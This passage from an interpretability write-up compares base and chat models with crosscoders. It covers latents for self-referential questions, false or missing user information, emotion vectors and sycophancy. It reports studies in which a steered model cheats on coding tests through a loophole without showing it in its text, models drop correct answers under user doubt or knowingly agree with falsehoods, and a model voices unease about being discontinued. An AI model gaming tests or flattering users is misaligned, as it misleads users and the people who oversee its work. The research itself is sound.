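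A latent in a difference dictionary isn't necessarily exclusive to the chat model. If a concept has magnitude 3 in the base model and 4 in the chat model, the dictionary may have a latent for the difference of 1. Latent Scaling would give that latent a ratio of 0.75 and exclude it, so the two techniques work best together. Dumas and colleagues also combined Latent Scaling with an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model, and found more chat-specific latents than in the crosscoder. This approach can miss new uses of an old concept, because an ordinary SAE represents all uses of the concept with a single latent. A crosscoder can learn a separate chat-only latent for the new uses.

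Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder combines the two designs. It rebuilds both models' activations, and an extra loss term trains its non-shared latents to predict the difference between those activations. Shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and can't take part in that prediction. The training text also includes replies from both models, to bring out differences in their behaviour. The method gave usable latents for all ten of the narrow fine-tunes they studied.

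A method built to look for differences might report ones that don't exist, so they also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. It produced no false differences. For every non-shared latent, their version of the relative norm measure stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths.

The researchers also applied the latents to the models from before the narrow fine-tuning. The original model correctly said no when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when they added the direction of the baking latent. A model can therefore respond to a direction that it doesn't normally activate, and tuning may sometimes do little more than make the model activate it.

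### Sections reserved for each model

In their comparison of different assistants, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary in advance. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one section for shared latents and one for each model alone. It rebuilds each model's activations from the shared section and that model's own section. A latent in one model's section has no direction in the other model, so training can't turn it into a shared latent.

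Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate pages for words that have no translation, so that they aren't forced into a match. An ordinary crosscoder is like a dictionary that has to pair every word, so it may match the French "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation".

Exclusive sections also make it easier to mistake a shared concept for one that belongs to a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually produced more false positives too. Some of these were shared concepts that had landed in an exclusive section. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the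 extra false positives because a safety auditor can check any latent on the list but would never see one that was left off.

In this design, a zero-length direction in the other model is no evidence of exclusivity, because the researchers set the length to zero themselves. They test exclusivity separately by learning a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using it to translate a latent's direction, and steering both models. If the two models then behave differently, the latent counts as more exclusive. Ordinary crosscoders have more latents at the low end of this scale, and the reserved sections have more at the high end.

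The design hasn't solved the comparison between Gemma's base and chat models. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that their method can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Their preliminary experiments on such pairs produced "mirror features", which are similar latents in both exclusive sections, much like the twins in Latent Decoupling. For chat tuning, the BatchTopK crosscoder and the difference dictionary, each combined with Latent Scaling, are currently better supported by evidence.

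Jiralerspong and Bricken found an exclusive latent in Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, that promotes the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The matching direction had almost no effect in Llama, but they don't infer that Llama lacks the concept. Llama can know the party's positions and represent them without a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

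## Latents for questions about the model and its feelings

The latent that separates "When were you scared?" from "When are people scared?" is number 2138 in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. To work out that it responds to personal questions, Minder and colleagues collected texts from five bands of activation strength, from barely active to near the maximum. They read the texts, guessed at a concept and tried the guess on prompts of their own. The figures of 57.1 and 15.7 are the latent's peaks on two such prompts, meaning its highest strength on any token. (A figure description in the post by Dumas and colleagues gives this latent the number 14350, which belongs to a latent for false statements.)

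Besides the word "you", the two questions differ in tense and scope. One uses the past tense to ask about a particular occasion, and the other uses the present tense to ask about a general pattern. Either difference could account for part of the gap. Prompts such as "When were people scared?" and "When are you scared?" would separate the effect of person from that of tense. The lower figure also needs explaining, since the latent keeps more than a quarter of its strength on a question about people in general, where a latent purely for questions about Gemma should not activate.

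The latent activates mostly on ordinary words, with template tokens making up 27.5% of its activations. It is therefore less likely than many chat-only latents to look new only because the base model handles the template badly. The low share of template tokens also suggests that the latent is involved more in reading the question than in summarizing it at the end of the user's turn.

### Self-identity and contested topics

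Minder and colleagues found two related latents in their L1 crosscoder. Latent 68066, which they label "self-identity", is highly active on questions about Gemma itself and on requests for personal opinions. It passes both tests for a chat-specific latent, with an error ratio of 0.055 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.276. Template tokens account for 72% of its activations, so it could be a summary, available just before the reply, that the question is about the model. But it is active mainly where the base model is weakest, so its low ratios are less convincing evidence that it is chat-specific than they seem.

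Latent 51408 is active on sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. It reaches 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and 0 on "What do you think about flowers?" This comparison is cleaner than the one for latent 2138 because only the topic changes. It shows that asking Gemma for an opinion isn't enough to activate the latent, but not whether a purely factual question about a war would activate it.

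Chat tuning may not have added latent 51408. Its error ratio of 0.197 is just under the cutoff of 0.2, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.590 is over the cutoff of 0.5. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios aren't particularly low and say they included the latent because it was interesting and they had found it early. Treating war and flowers differently would also help a base model predict text, since people who write about war hedge, argue and take sides.

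### What latent 2138 might represent

Activity on "When were you scared?" could represent at least four different things:

- that the question is about whoever it addresses, human or not
- that the addressee is an AI
- something the model has learned about itself, such as that it has no body or that Google trained it
- a state the model is in, such as fear

The latent can't simply represent that the addressee is an AI, because Gemma is the addressee of both questions about fear, yet the peak is nearly three-quarters lower for one than for the other. The latent could still represent that the addressee being an AI matters for the answer, and the table uses this version. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the activity expected under each interpretation.

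| Prompt | About the addressee | Being an AI matters | Knowledge of itself | Present state | Published peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| "When were you scared?" | strong | strong | strong | weak | 57.1 |
| "When are people scared?" | weak | weak | weak | weak | 15.7 |
| "When were you scared?", to Gemma playing a retired firefighter | strong | weak | weak | weak | none |
| "When were you scared?", to Gemma playing a computer in a film | strong | strong | weak | weak | none |
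| "Can a language model be scared?" | weak | strong | unclear | weak | none |
| "What do you think about flowers?" | strong | unclear | weak | weak | none |
| "I was so scared last night." | weak | weak | weak | unclear | none |

Minder and colleagues published results for the first two prompts. The other five are proposals, although latent 2138 probably activates somewhat on requests for an opinion, because its description includes preferences.

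The published pair of questions is evidence against the latent representing a present emotional state. Neither question contains anything frightening, and a question about past fear is no more threatening than one about other people's fear. The simplest account is that the latent responds to questions about the addressee, especially on personal subjects. The emotional subject would then explain why the latent is still somewhat active on "When are people scared?"

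The firefighter prompt would be the most informative to run. If the latent still activated strongly, it would probably be part of how the network handles questions to any character, which a base model also has to do. If it barely activated, it would be tied to the Assistant or to AI.

Dumas and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence about self-knowledge. They replaced the layers of Gemma's base model one after another with layers from the chat model, and asked each hybrid "Who trained you?" Hybrids with few chat layers answered with ChatGPT and OpenAI. The correct answer, Gemma and Google, appeared only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the early chat layers represent being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers map this to the best-known chatbot in their training data. Latent 2138 comes from layer 13, so it may be active before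 the network has computed which assistant it is writing for. But layer 13 could also contain the name in a form that only the later chat layers can use.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, wrote roughly 50 questions on consciousness and subjective experience that would suit further tests. Each question has three nearly identical versions, one about "you", one about large language models and one about humans. Measuring latent 2138 on these versions would distinguish its response to questions about the addressee from its response to questions about AI. Kaiser and Enderby used the questions to compare models' answers with what the models' activations indicate about the truth.

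### What is active when a model answers about itself

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic found that asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself activated latents for ghosts, souls and angels, and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. They concluded that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on familiar ideas about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They also cautioned that activity in a latent related to self-awareness doesn't imply that the model is self-aware.

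These latents may contribute little to the reply. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played, in the same work, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. One of the most active latents in an answer about the model's inner life could likewise reflect an association that has little effect on the answer. The dictionary also covered only the chat model, so it can't show what tuning added, and any base model's training data will include plenty of text about ghosts and insincere politeness.

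Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, give a more detailed account for a later chat model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words in advance instead of training a dictionary and labelling its latents afterwards. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who experiences it. The researchers averaged the activations within each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions:

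$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{e'}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_e$ is the mean activation on stories about the emotion $e$. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, so that the result, called an emotion vector, would depend less on features unrelated to emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one the researchers expected in the reply. In one, the user says that AI systems make them nervous and asks what the model thinks. Each reply follows the word "Assistant" and a colon. The emotion vectors were active in different proportions at the end of the user's message and at this colon. Activity at the colon predicted activity over the first 20 tokens of the reply better ($r = 0.87$) than activity at the end of the user's message did ($r = 0.59$), so the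 network seems to prepare the emotional tone of a reply before writing its first word. The corresponding position in Gemma's format is a template token, where latent 68066 is often active.

This is the frightened-user case from the table, with emotion vectors instead of latent 2138. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested something close to the role-play case. They found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the emotions of the other speaker. When they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, they got almost the same directions. They found no set reserved for the Assistant's emotions, though they can't rule one out. These results make it more plausible that latent 2138 would respond to questions put to a role-played human, but a direction for fear and a latent for questions about fear could behave differently.

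### Effects on preferences and the influence of tuning

Some of the experiments used questions very close to those that activate latent 2138. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model "How would you feel about" each of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and measured the activation of emotion vectors on the words naming each activity. Separately, they had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The scores had a correlation of 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector.

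Steering showed that the vectors can influence the choices. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens of an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of an effect than there is for latent 2138.

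The base model's preferences and emotion vector activity on these activities were highly correlated with the chat model's, except on misaligned and unsafe tasks, which the chat model liked less. Tuning seems to have changed the answers to "How would you feel about...?" mainly where developers had a reason to change them.

The shift was easier to see on more personal prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the base and chat models how they felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop serving them. The "docile" vector was active in both. After tuning, the "brooding" vector was much more active, and the "cheerful" and "self-confident" vectors were less active. The base model replied that it was an AI assistant without personal desires or fears about its own existence. The chat model replied that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was something unsettling about obsolescence.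 Tuning made the answer more emotional in this case, so tuning doesn't simply teach a model to deny having feelings.

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion vectors for both models and assumed that their meaning had not changed. They could measure whether tuning made an existing direction more or less active, but they could not discover an emotion direction that only the chat model has. A crosscoder searches for such directions, so a chat-specific latent for personal questions is compatible with the inherited emotion vectors. Chat tuning could have added a way of recognising the question, while mechanisms from before tuning still produce most of the answer's emotional content.

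### Deception latents and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied latents that affect whether a model claims to be conscious. They first instructed models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding the output back into the input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models tested reported an experience in 96% to 100% of trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66%. When asked the question without this preparation, Claude 4 Opus reported an experience in every trial and the other six models in none.

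In their experiment on latents, Berg and colleagues used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and selected latents with labels related to deception and roleplay. After the self-referential prompt, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" In each trial they either suppressed or amplified two to four of the latents together. The model's answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials with the latents suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified.

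Berg and colleagues point out that amplifying roleplay latents produced fewer claims of experience, whereas one would expect more if the claims were roleplay. They suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies experience. As further support, they found that the same latents affect honesty on other subjects. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

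That comparison is weaker than it appears because both conditions are steered. Amplifying deception latents could make answers worse even if suppressing them makes answers no more honest than usual. It is also unclear what suppressing a latent means. An SAE latent's activation is never negative on real text, so subtracting its direction where it is inactive puts the network in a state that the latent's label doesn't describe.

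On the control prompts, which lacked the self-referential instructions, the model never claimed an experience, whether the latents were suppressed or amplified. If the latents had been hiding a standing belief that the model is conscious, suppressing them should have revealed it there too. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect depends on self-referential processing. But the instructions also read like the opening of a meditation exercise, and a network that predicts text may continue them in the voice of someone meditating. The three controls were a history-writing task, a request for ideas about consciousness, and the question with no preparation. None calls for a contemplative first-person voice without self-reference, so they don't rule this out.

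Berg and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay, in which case roleplay latents would not be expected to be active. They also consider whether suppressing the latents only weakens the trained habit of denying consciousness. Against this, they report that the same steering had little or no systematic effect on violent, sexual, political and other content that tuning discourages. The habit of denying consciousness could still depend on a separate mechanism, and they accept that a proper test would need base models. Their SAE was for the chat model only, so the result doesn't show that chat tuning added the deception latents.

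Kaiser and Enderby, by contrast, tested Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models of up to 70 billion parameters and found no clear evidence that the models were untruthful when they denied being conscious. The models attributed consciousness to humans but denied having it themselves. The researchers checked these denials with classifiers trained on activations from questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. A classifier could score well on such questions just by predicting the word the model was about to output, so they added copies of the questions with an instruction always to answer "yes" or always to answer "no", which often made the output differ from the truth.

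Classifiers that work on questions about bruises may not work on questions about consciousness, where nobody knows the right answer. They could also be detecting what chat tuning taught the model to treat as correct. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kaiser and Enderby asked ordinary questions, and Berg and colleagues' Llama model also gave denials without the self-referential prompt, even when they suppressed its deception latents. Together, the results are more consistent with claims that depend heavily on the prompt than with a hidden belief that is always present.

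### Introspection and feeling

Finding a latent for personal questions is almost no evidence for or against the model having feelings, because the latent would be useful either way. A chatbot that answers "I'm an AI, so I haven't been scared" has to recognise the question just as reliably as one that describes a fear.

The activation of latent 2138 isn't evidence of introspection either. Researchers testing for introspection look for reports about an internal state that depend on that state. The words of "When were you scared?" are enough to activate the latent, and a reader who knew nothing about Gemma's activations could sort the same questions just as well. To test for introspection, an experimenter has to change the internal state while keeping the words the same.

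*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by injecting the direction for a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model to report on its internal state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a full prompt for this kind of test. The prompt tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" and that half of the trials are controls, then asks whether it detects a thought and what the thought is about. The controls identify a model that always answers yes, and asking for the concept makes lucky guesses less likely.

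*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports at least a limited, functional form of introspection, with the best results from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. Success doesn't show that a model's everyday remarks about itself are accurate, because injection puts the model in an unnatural situation. The finding also may not hold for other models. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed attempt to reproduce it on a large open chat model. That paper also notes that the base models in the Claude results scored at or below zero, which suggests that the ability depends on later training. None of this work bears directly on latent 2138, which comes from a much smaller model.

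An internal state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in what it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude coding tasks whose tests it could pass by exploiting a loophole. As they increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, measured relative to the usual size of the activations, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript, the steered model cheated while its text showed no clear sign of desperation. Researchers who want to know which emotion representations are active would do better to measure them than to ask the model.

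Even measuring an emotion vector does not show that the model has a feeling. The vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including the emotions of users and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a classifier for a character's lasting emotional state, whether or not the character was expressing it. It did well on held-out dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The researchers describe what they found as "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

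*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even the functional comparison only partly succeeds. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the vectors are consistent and discrete. Emotions in animals and people also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation over time, but the paper finds only changes in Claude's output.

Steering with latent 2138 would be a more practical next step than arguing about feelings. If the latent marks questions about the addressee, adding its direction to "When are people scared?" should make Gemma answer about itself, and removing it from "When were you scared?" should produce a general answer about people. If removing it instead made Gemma describe a time it was scared, the latent would look more like a trigger for the reminder that it is an AI.

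## Latents for false, missing and unavailable information

Minder and colleagues found chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B for messages that contain false information (latent 62019), leave out information the reply needs (58070), or ask for information the model can't access (6583). These three have the highest relative norm differences of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder, and all three pass the stricter test for chat-specific latents.

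The table lists them with some related latents. The last column shows how many of each latent's activations fall on template tokens.

| Latent | Crosscoder | Active on | Template tokens |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 14350 | BatchTopK | false information from the user | 16.0% |
| 62019 | BatchTopK | false information from the user | 47.5% |
| 58070 | BatchTopK | requests with information missing | 24.8% |
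| 6583 | BatchTopK | questions about things the model has no access to | 38.7% |
| 50586 | BatchTopK | the end of a joke | 68.3% |
| 57717 | L1 | requests beyond the model's knowledge or abilities | 93.3% |
| 72073 | L1 | requests that need reinterpreting or clarifying | 91.6% |

### What the latents respond to

Latent 14350 reaches 48.0 on "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" and 0 on "The Eiffel tower is in Paris". Only one word differs, so the latent isn't responding to the tower, to statements about places or to messages that contain no question. It could be responding to the false claim or to "Texas" being an unlikely word at that point. A surprising truth would separate the two explanations, such as the fact that T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus. If Gemma has learned this and latent 14350 stays at 0 when a user mentions it, the latent probably responds to falsehood.

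Latent 62019 responds to the same kind of message as latent 14350 but is active on template tokens much more often. Perhaps latent 14350 marks the mistake where it occurs, and latent 62019 makes information about it available where the reply begins. Latent 62019 can't depend directly on latent 14350, because both come from layer 13 and information passes from one token to another only between layers. Both would have to depend on something earlier in the network.

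The evidence for latent 6583 is better because Minder and colleagues published two pairs of questions. The latent's value is 0 on "Who are the Giants?" and 46.4 on "How did the Giants play in the MLB yesterday?" It is 0 on "What determines the current Gold price?" and 52.4 on "What is the current Gold price?" The second pair is especially useful because both questions contain "current Gold price", so that phrase alone can't explain the difference. The latent seems to distinguish questions that general knowledge can answer from those that need fresh data.

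However, both of the active examples concern recent events. A question about something else Gemma has no access to, such as what a user ate for breakfast in 2019, would show whether the latent covers unavailable information in general. Latent 57717 in the L1 crosscoder looks broader, reaching 29.5 on an example about something invented and 9.7 on one about the model's capabilities. But it is active almost entirely on template tokens, so it is weaker evidence of something that chat tuning added.

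### False sentences, beliefs and assumptions

Minder and colleagues describe latent 14350 as detecting that the user is providing false information. Their example, "The Eiffel tower is in Texas", is both a false sentence and a false claim by the user, so it doesn't show which of these the latent detects. One test would be to ask the model to translate the sentence into French. The user asserts nothing in that request, so the latent should be active only if it detects false sentences regardless of who asserts them. Another test would be to put the sentence in the model's turn.

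A user can also assume something false without stating it, as in "Which city in Texas has the Eiffel Tower?" Models answer such questions less accurately the more strongly the wording presupposes the falsehood. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) compares five levels of presupposition. With reasoning off, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on false claims fell from 72.7% at the weakest level to 15.5% at the strongest. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 52.9%.

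*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) attributes false answers to questions with false assumptions partly to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. These "false premise heads" use the words around the current token, regardless of whether the false object fits the subject of the question. If Gemma works similarly, latent 14350 may respond weakly to false assumptions even where it responds strongly to false statements.

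"Cats are better than dogs" is a different kind of statement, because a model can disagree with it but can't show that it is false. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, had users take each side of 25 topics in separate conversations with Llama 3 8B, instructed to chat like a friend. The model endorsed plain falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, less than 6% of the time. On seven other topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, it agreed with 93% of statements on average, whichever side the user took.

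Models seem to differ in whether they represent the two cases alike. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built conversations in which the assistant either corrects a false claim or declines to endorse an opinion, and the user then pushes back. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell replies that gave in from replies that held firm. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random reply that gave in above a random reply that held firm, so guessing scores 0.5.

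In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on false claims scored 0.98 on false claims and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61. The steering directions for giving in to false claims and giving in to opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. These probes detect the assistant giving in, which is a later step than detecting the mistake, so they don't show what latent 14350 does with opinions.

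### Fiction, jokes, outdated facts and wrong corrections

An assistant shouldn't correct every false sentence. If a user is writing a novel in which the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, a good reply accepts the premise. The novelist's request would activate a latent that tracks falsehood but not one that tracks the need for a correction. No published work seems to have measured latent 14350 on fiction.

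Jokes raise the same problem. The crosscoder's latent 50586 is active after jokes and other humour, mostly on template tokens, so the chat model represents humour before it starts to reply. Nobody appears to have checked whether a joke containing a falsehood also activates latent 14350, or whether the two latents interact.

No latent of this kind can solve the problem of outdated facts alone. If a country has changed its prime minister since Gemma's training, a user who names the new one contradicts what Gemma learned, and latent 14350 could mark a true statement as false. The closest experiment used new names rather than changed facts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found that latents for unfamiliar things were more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ends. But the country in the example is familiar, so those latents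 would not signal that the fact had changed.

In the last case, the model has given a right answer and the user wrongly objects. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked two small chat models the TruthfulQA questions and then replied with a phrase such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma 3 4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 51.7%. Gemma changed a right answer to a wrong one on 21% of all questions, and a wrong answer to a right one on 11%.

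The user's objection in this experiment doesn't state a specific false fact, so a latent for false statements would have little to activate on. Genadi and colleagues found that the attention heads most involved in giving in to the objection attend especially to the words expressing doubt. Steering those heads reduced how often the models abandoned their answers, to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. The steering directions overlapped only slightly with directions other researchers had found for truthfulness, which suggests that a model's response to doubt depends partly on something other than how it represents truth.

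Minder and colleagues give one relevant example, latent 72073, which is strongly active when a request needs clarifying and only weakly active when the user points out a mistake by the model. They don't compare justified corrections with mistaken ones.

### What chat tuning could have added

Base models already represent much of what these latents would need. Ferrando and colleagues studied whether a model recognises the name of a basketball player, film, city or song. They counted a name as known if the model could correctly complete at least two facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each latent $j$ in SAEs trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, they computed a separation score,

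$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where each $f_j$ is the fraction of names in that group on which the latent is active. A score of 1 would mean that the latent is active on every unknown name and on no known one. They then chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, so that it could not succeed on films alone. The resulting latent is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the film title "20 Angry Men". Its counterpart for known names is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The best latents are in the middle layers, close to where the crosscoder found its latents for false and missing information.

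Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model with these directions from the base model. Strengthening the direction for unknown names made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the direction for known names made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown. This steering was very strong, at about twice the usual length of the activation. Refusals dropped sharply when they instead changed the network's weights so that no component could write along the unknown direction, which is more convincing evidence because the intervention is gentler. Chat tuning therefore seems to have linked refusals to a representation of familiarity that the base model already had.

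Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, has a more elaborate version of this mechanism. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the Assistant apologises for having no record of him. The same network completes a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball" when the prompt lacks the chat format. Much of the difference comes from a group of "can't answer" latents, which are active by default on prompts in the chat format and promote the apology. Latents for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while latents for familiar people and known answers suppress them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the suppression is strong enough that the model answers "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the latents for known answers on the Batkin question makes the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

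In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same "can't answer" latents are also active when the Assistant questions the premise of a user's question, so the model uses some of the same latents to respond to false assumptions and to handle a lack of knowledge. Gemma's crosscoder, by contrast, has separate latents for false and unavailable information.

This circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is an unreliable sign that the model knows the answer. When a user asks for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model names a famous one that he didn't write, apparently because his familiar name partly suppresses the "can't answer" latents. The circuit is also only part of the explanation. Interventions must be strong to have much effect, and activating the latents for unfamiliar names on the Jordan question doesn't make the model refuse.

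Even if the model represented familiarity and truth before chat tuning, tuning could still have linked them to the Assistant's reply or combined many specific signals into a general one. Something similar seems to have happened with harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Latents for particular dangers are active on ordinary text and feed general "harmful request" latents that are active mainly in chat dialogues. Gemma's base model might likewise have separate signals for errors in geography and arithmetic, and latent 14350 might combine them when the text is a conversation with an assistant.

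Of these latents, 6583 is the best candidate for a new concept. People on forums often correct each other or ask for missing details, so a base model needs to predict both. But a person asked for the gold price can look it up, and very little text written before chatbots has a speaker whose knowledge stops on a particular date. However, when Ferrando and colleagues used a direction from the base model to make Gemma refuse the question about LeBron James, the reply was that it couldn't provide "real-time information". A base-model direction can therefore trigger the kind of reply that latent 6583 seems to prepare.

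### Registering a mistake and agreeing anyway

Noticing an error is of little use to the user if the reply goes along with it. Researchers have found persona vectors for traits including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. Dumas and colleagues open their post by asking whether comparing models could have caught an "absurdly sycophantic" update that OpenAI released. Such a comparison should look for different things depending on whether the model fails to register the user's mistake or registers it and agrees anyway.

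Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation, using twelve open models that include the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. One set of prompts has a user express either a right or a wrong opinion about a trivia question. Another set, about different facts, has the model judge isolated statements as true or false. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output changes between the right and wrong versions:

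$$w_h = \lVert W_h\,(\bar{\mathbf{v}}_h^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{v}}_h^{-})\rVert$$

The vectors $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_h^{+}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_h^{-}$ are the head's average values on the two versions, and the matrix $W_h$ converts them into what the head adds to the residual stream. Gemma has 208 heads. Pandey listed the 15 heads with the largest changes for each task, and 13 were on both lists. Two random lists would share about one head ($15^2/208 \approx 1.1$).

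When Pandey then silenced the shared heads, Gemma's rate of agreeing with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So these heads help Gemma resist a mistaken user, but it can judge statements without them. The knowledge must also exist elsewhere in the network, and the heads connect it to the reply. The corresponding result for Qwen3 8B is weaker evidence, because its accuracy was 50% before and after, which is what guessing would give on a balanced set of true and false statements.

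These measurements average over all the prompts with wrong opinions, and on most of those prompts Gemma does not agree with the user. The signal could therefore appear in the average even if it were missing on exactly the prompts where Gemma does agree.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, come closer to closing the gap by comparing agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. They used only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no view, so ignorance can't explain the agreement. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97. The network's activations therefore differ when a reply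 endorses a falsehood, even if the reply sounds exactly like honest agreement. But without steering, the model almost never agreed with false claims on these questions, so it can't have produced most of the sycophantic replies on its own.

Two test datasets from October 2026 use similar controls. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs conversations in which the user's pressure and the assistant's reply are identical and only the truth of the claim differs, and keeps only facts that a model judges correctly. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the non-sycophantic examples are honest agreement with a user who is right, so a probe that has only learned to recognise agreement gets them wrong. Measuring latents 14350 and 62019 on such pairs, and selecting the cases in which Gemma itself gives in to the user, would directly test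 whether it registers the mistakes it endorses.

Pandey's other results suggest that training mainly changes what happens after detection. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share a base model but differ in later training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 only fell from 57 to 51. Removing the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one, so the newer model seems to rely on it more. Some of the structure also predates chat tuning. In the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the two lists of 15 heads had 7 in common, about ten times as many as expected by chance.

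There is similar evidence for the model that latent 14350 comes from. Pandey applied an SAE to layer 12 of Gemma's chat version and ranked the SAE's latents by their importance for each task. Of the top 100 for wrong opinions, 24 were also in the top 100 for false statements, 39 times the number expected by chance. The SAE belongs to the collection that Ferrando and colleagues used, whose SAEs for this size of Gemma were trained only on the base model. Directions learned from the base model thus capture part of what distinguishes a mistaken user, one layer before latent 14350. This leaves less that the latent could have added, though it may still turn a general representation of error into a correction.

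Researchers who want to strengthen that correction have to avoid making the model reject true statements as well. Buchan steered Llama 3 8B with a direction computed from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing. Agreement fell by 89% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also fell by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round, even though the model's activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different subspaces. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a direction that contrasts agreement with false claims against all other replies, including honest agreement. Adding it increased agreement with false claims and had little effect on honest agreement. An experimenter who steers with latent 14350 would likewise need to check that the model corrects users who put the Eiffel Tower in Texas and still agrees with those who put it in Paris.

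## Latents of the Assistant and of the roles it plays

The latents in the last two sections respond to what the user writes, but others influence who seems to be answering. A chat model answers as the Assistant by default, but on request it will answer as a pirate or write a story in which a pirate speaks. If the Assistant has latents of its own, they could switch off when the model plays another character or stay active throughout.

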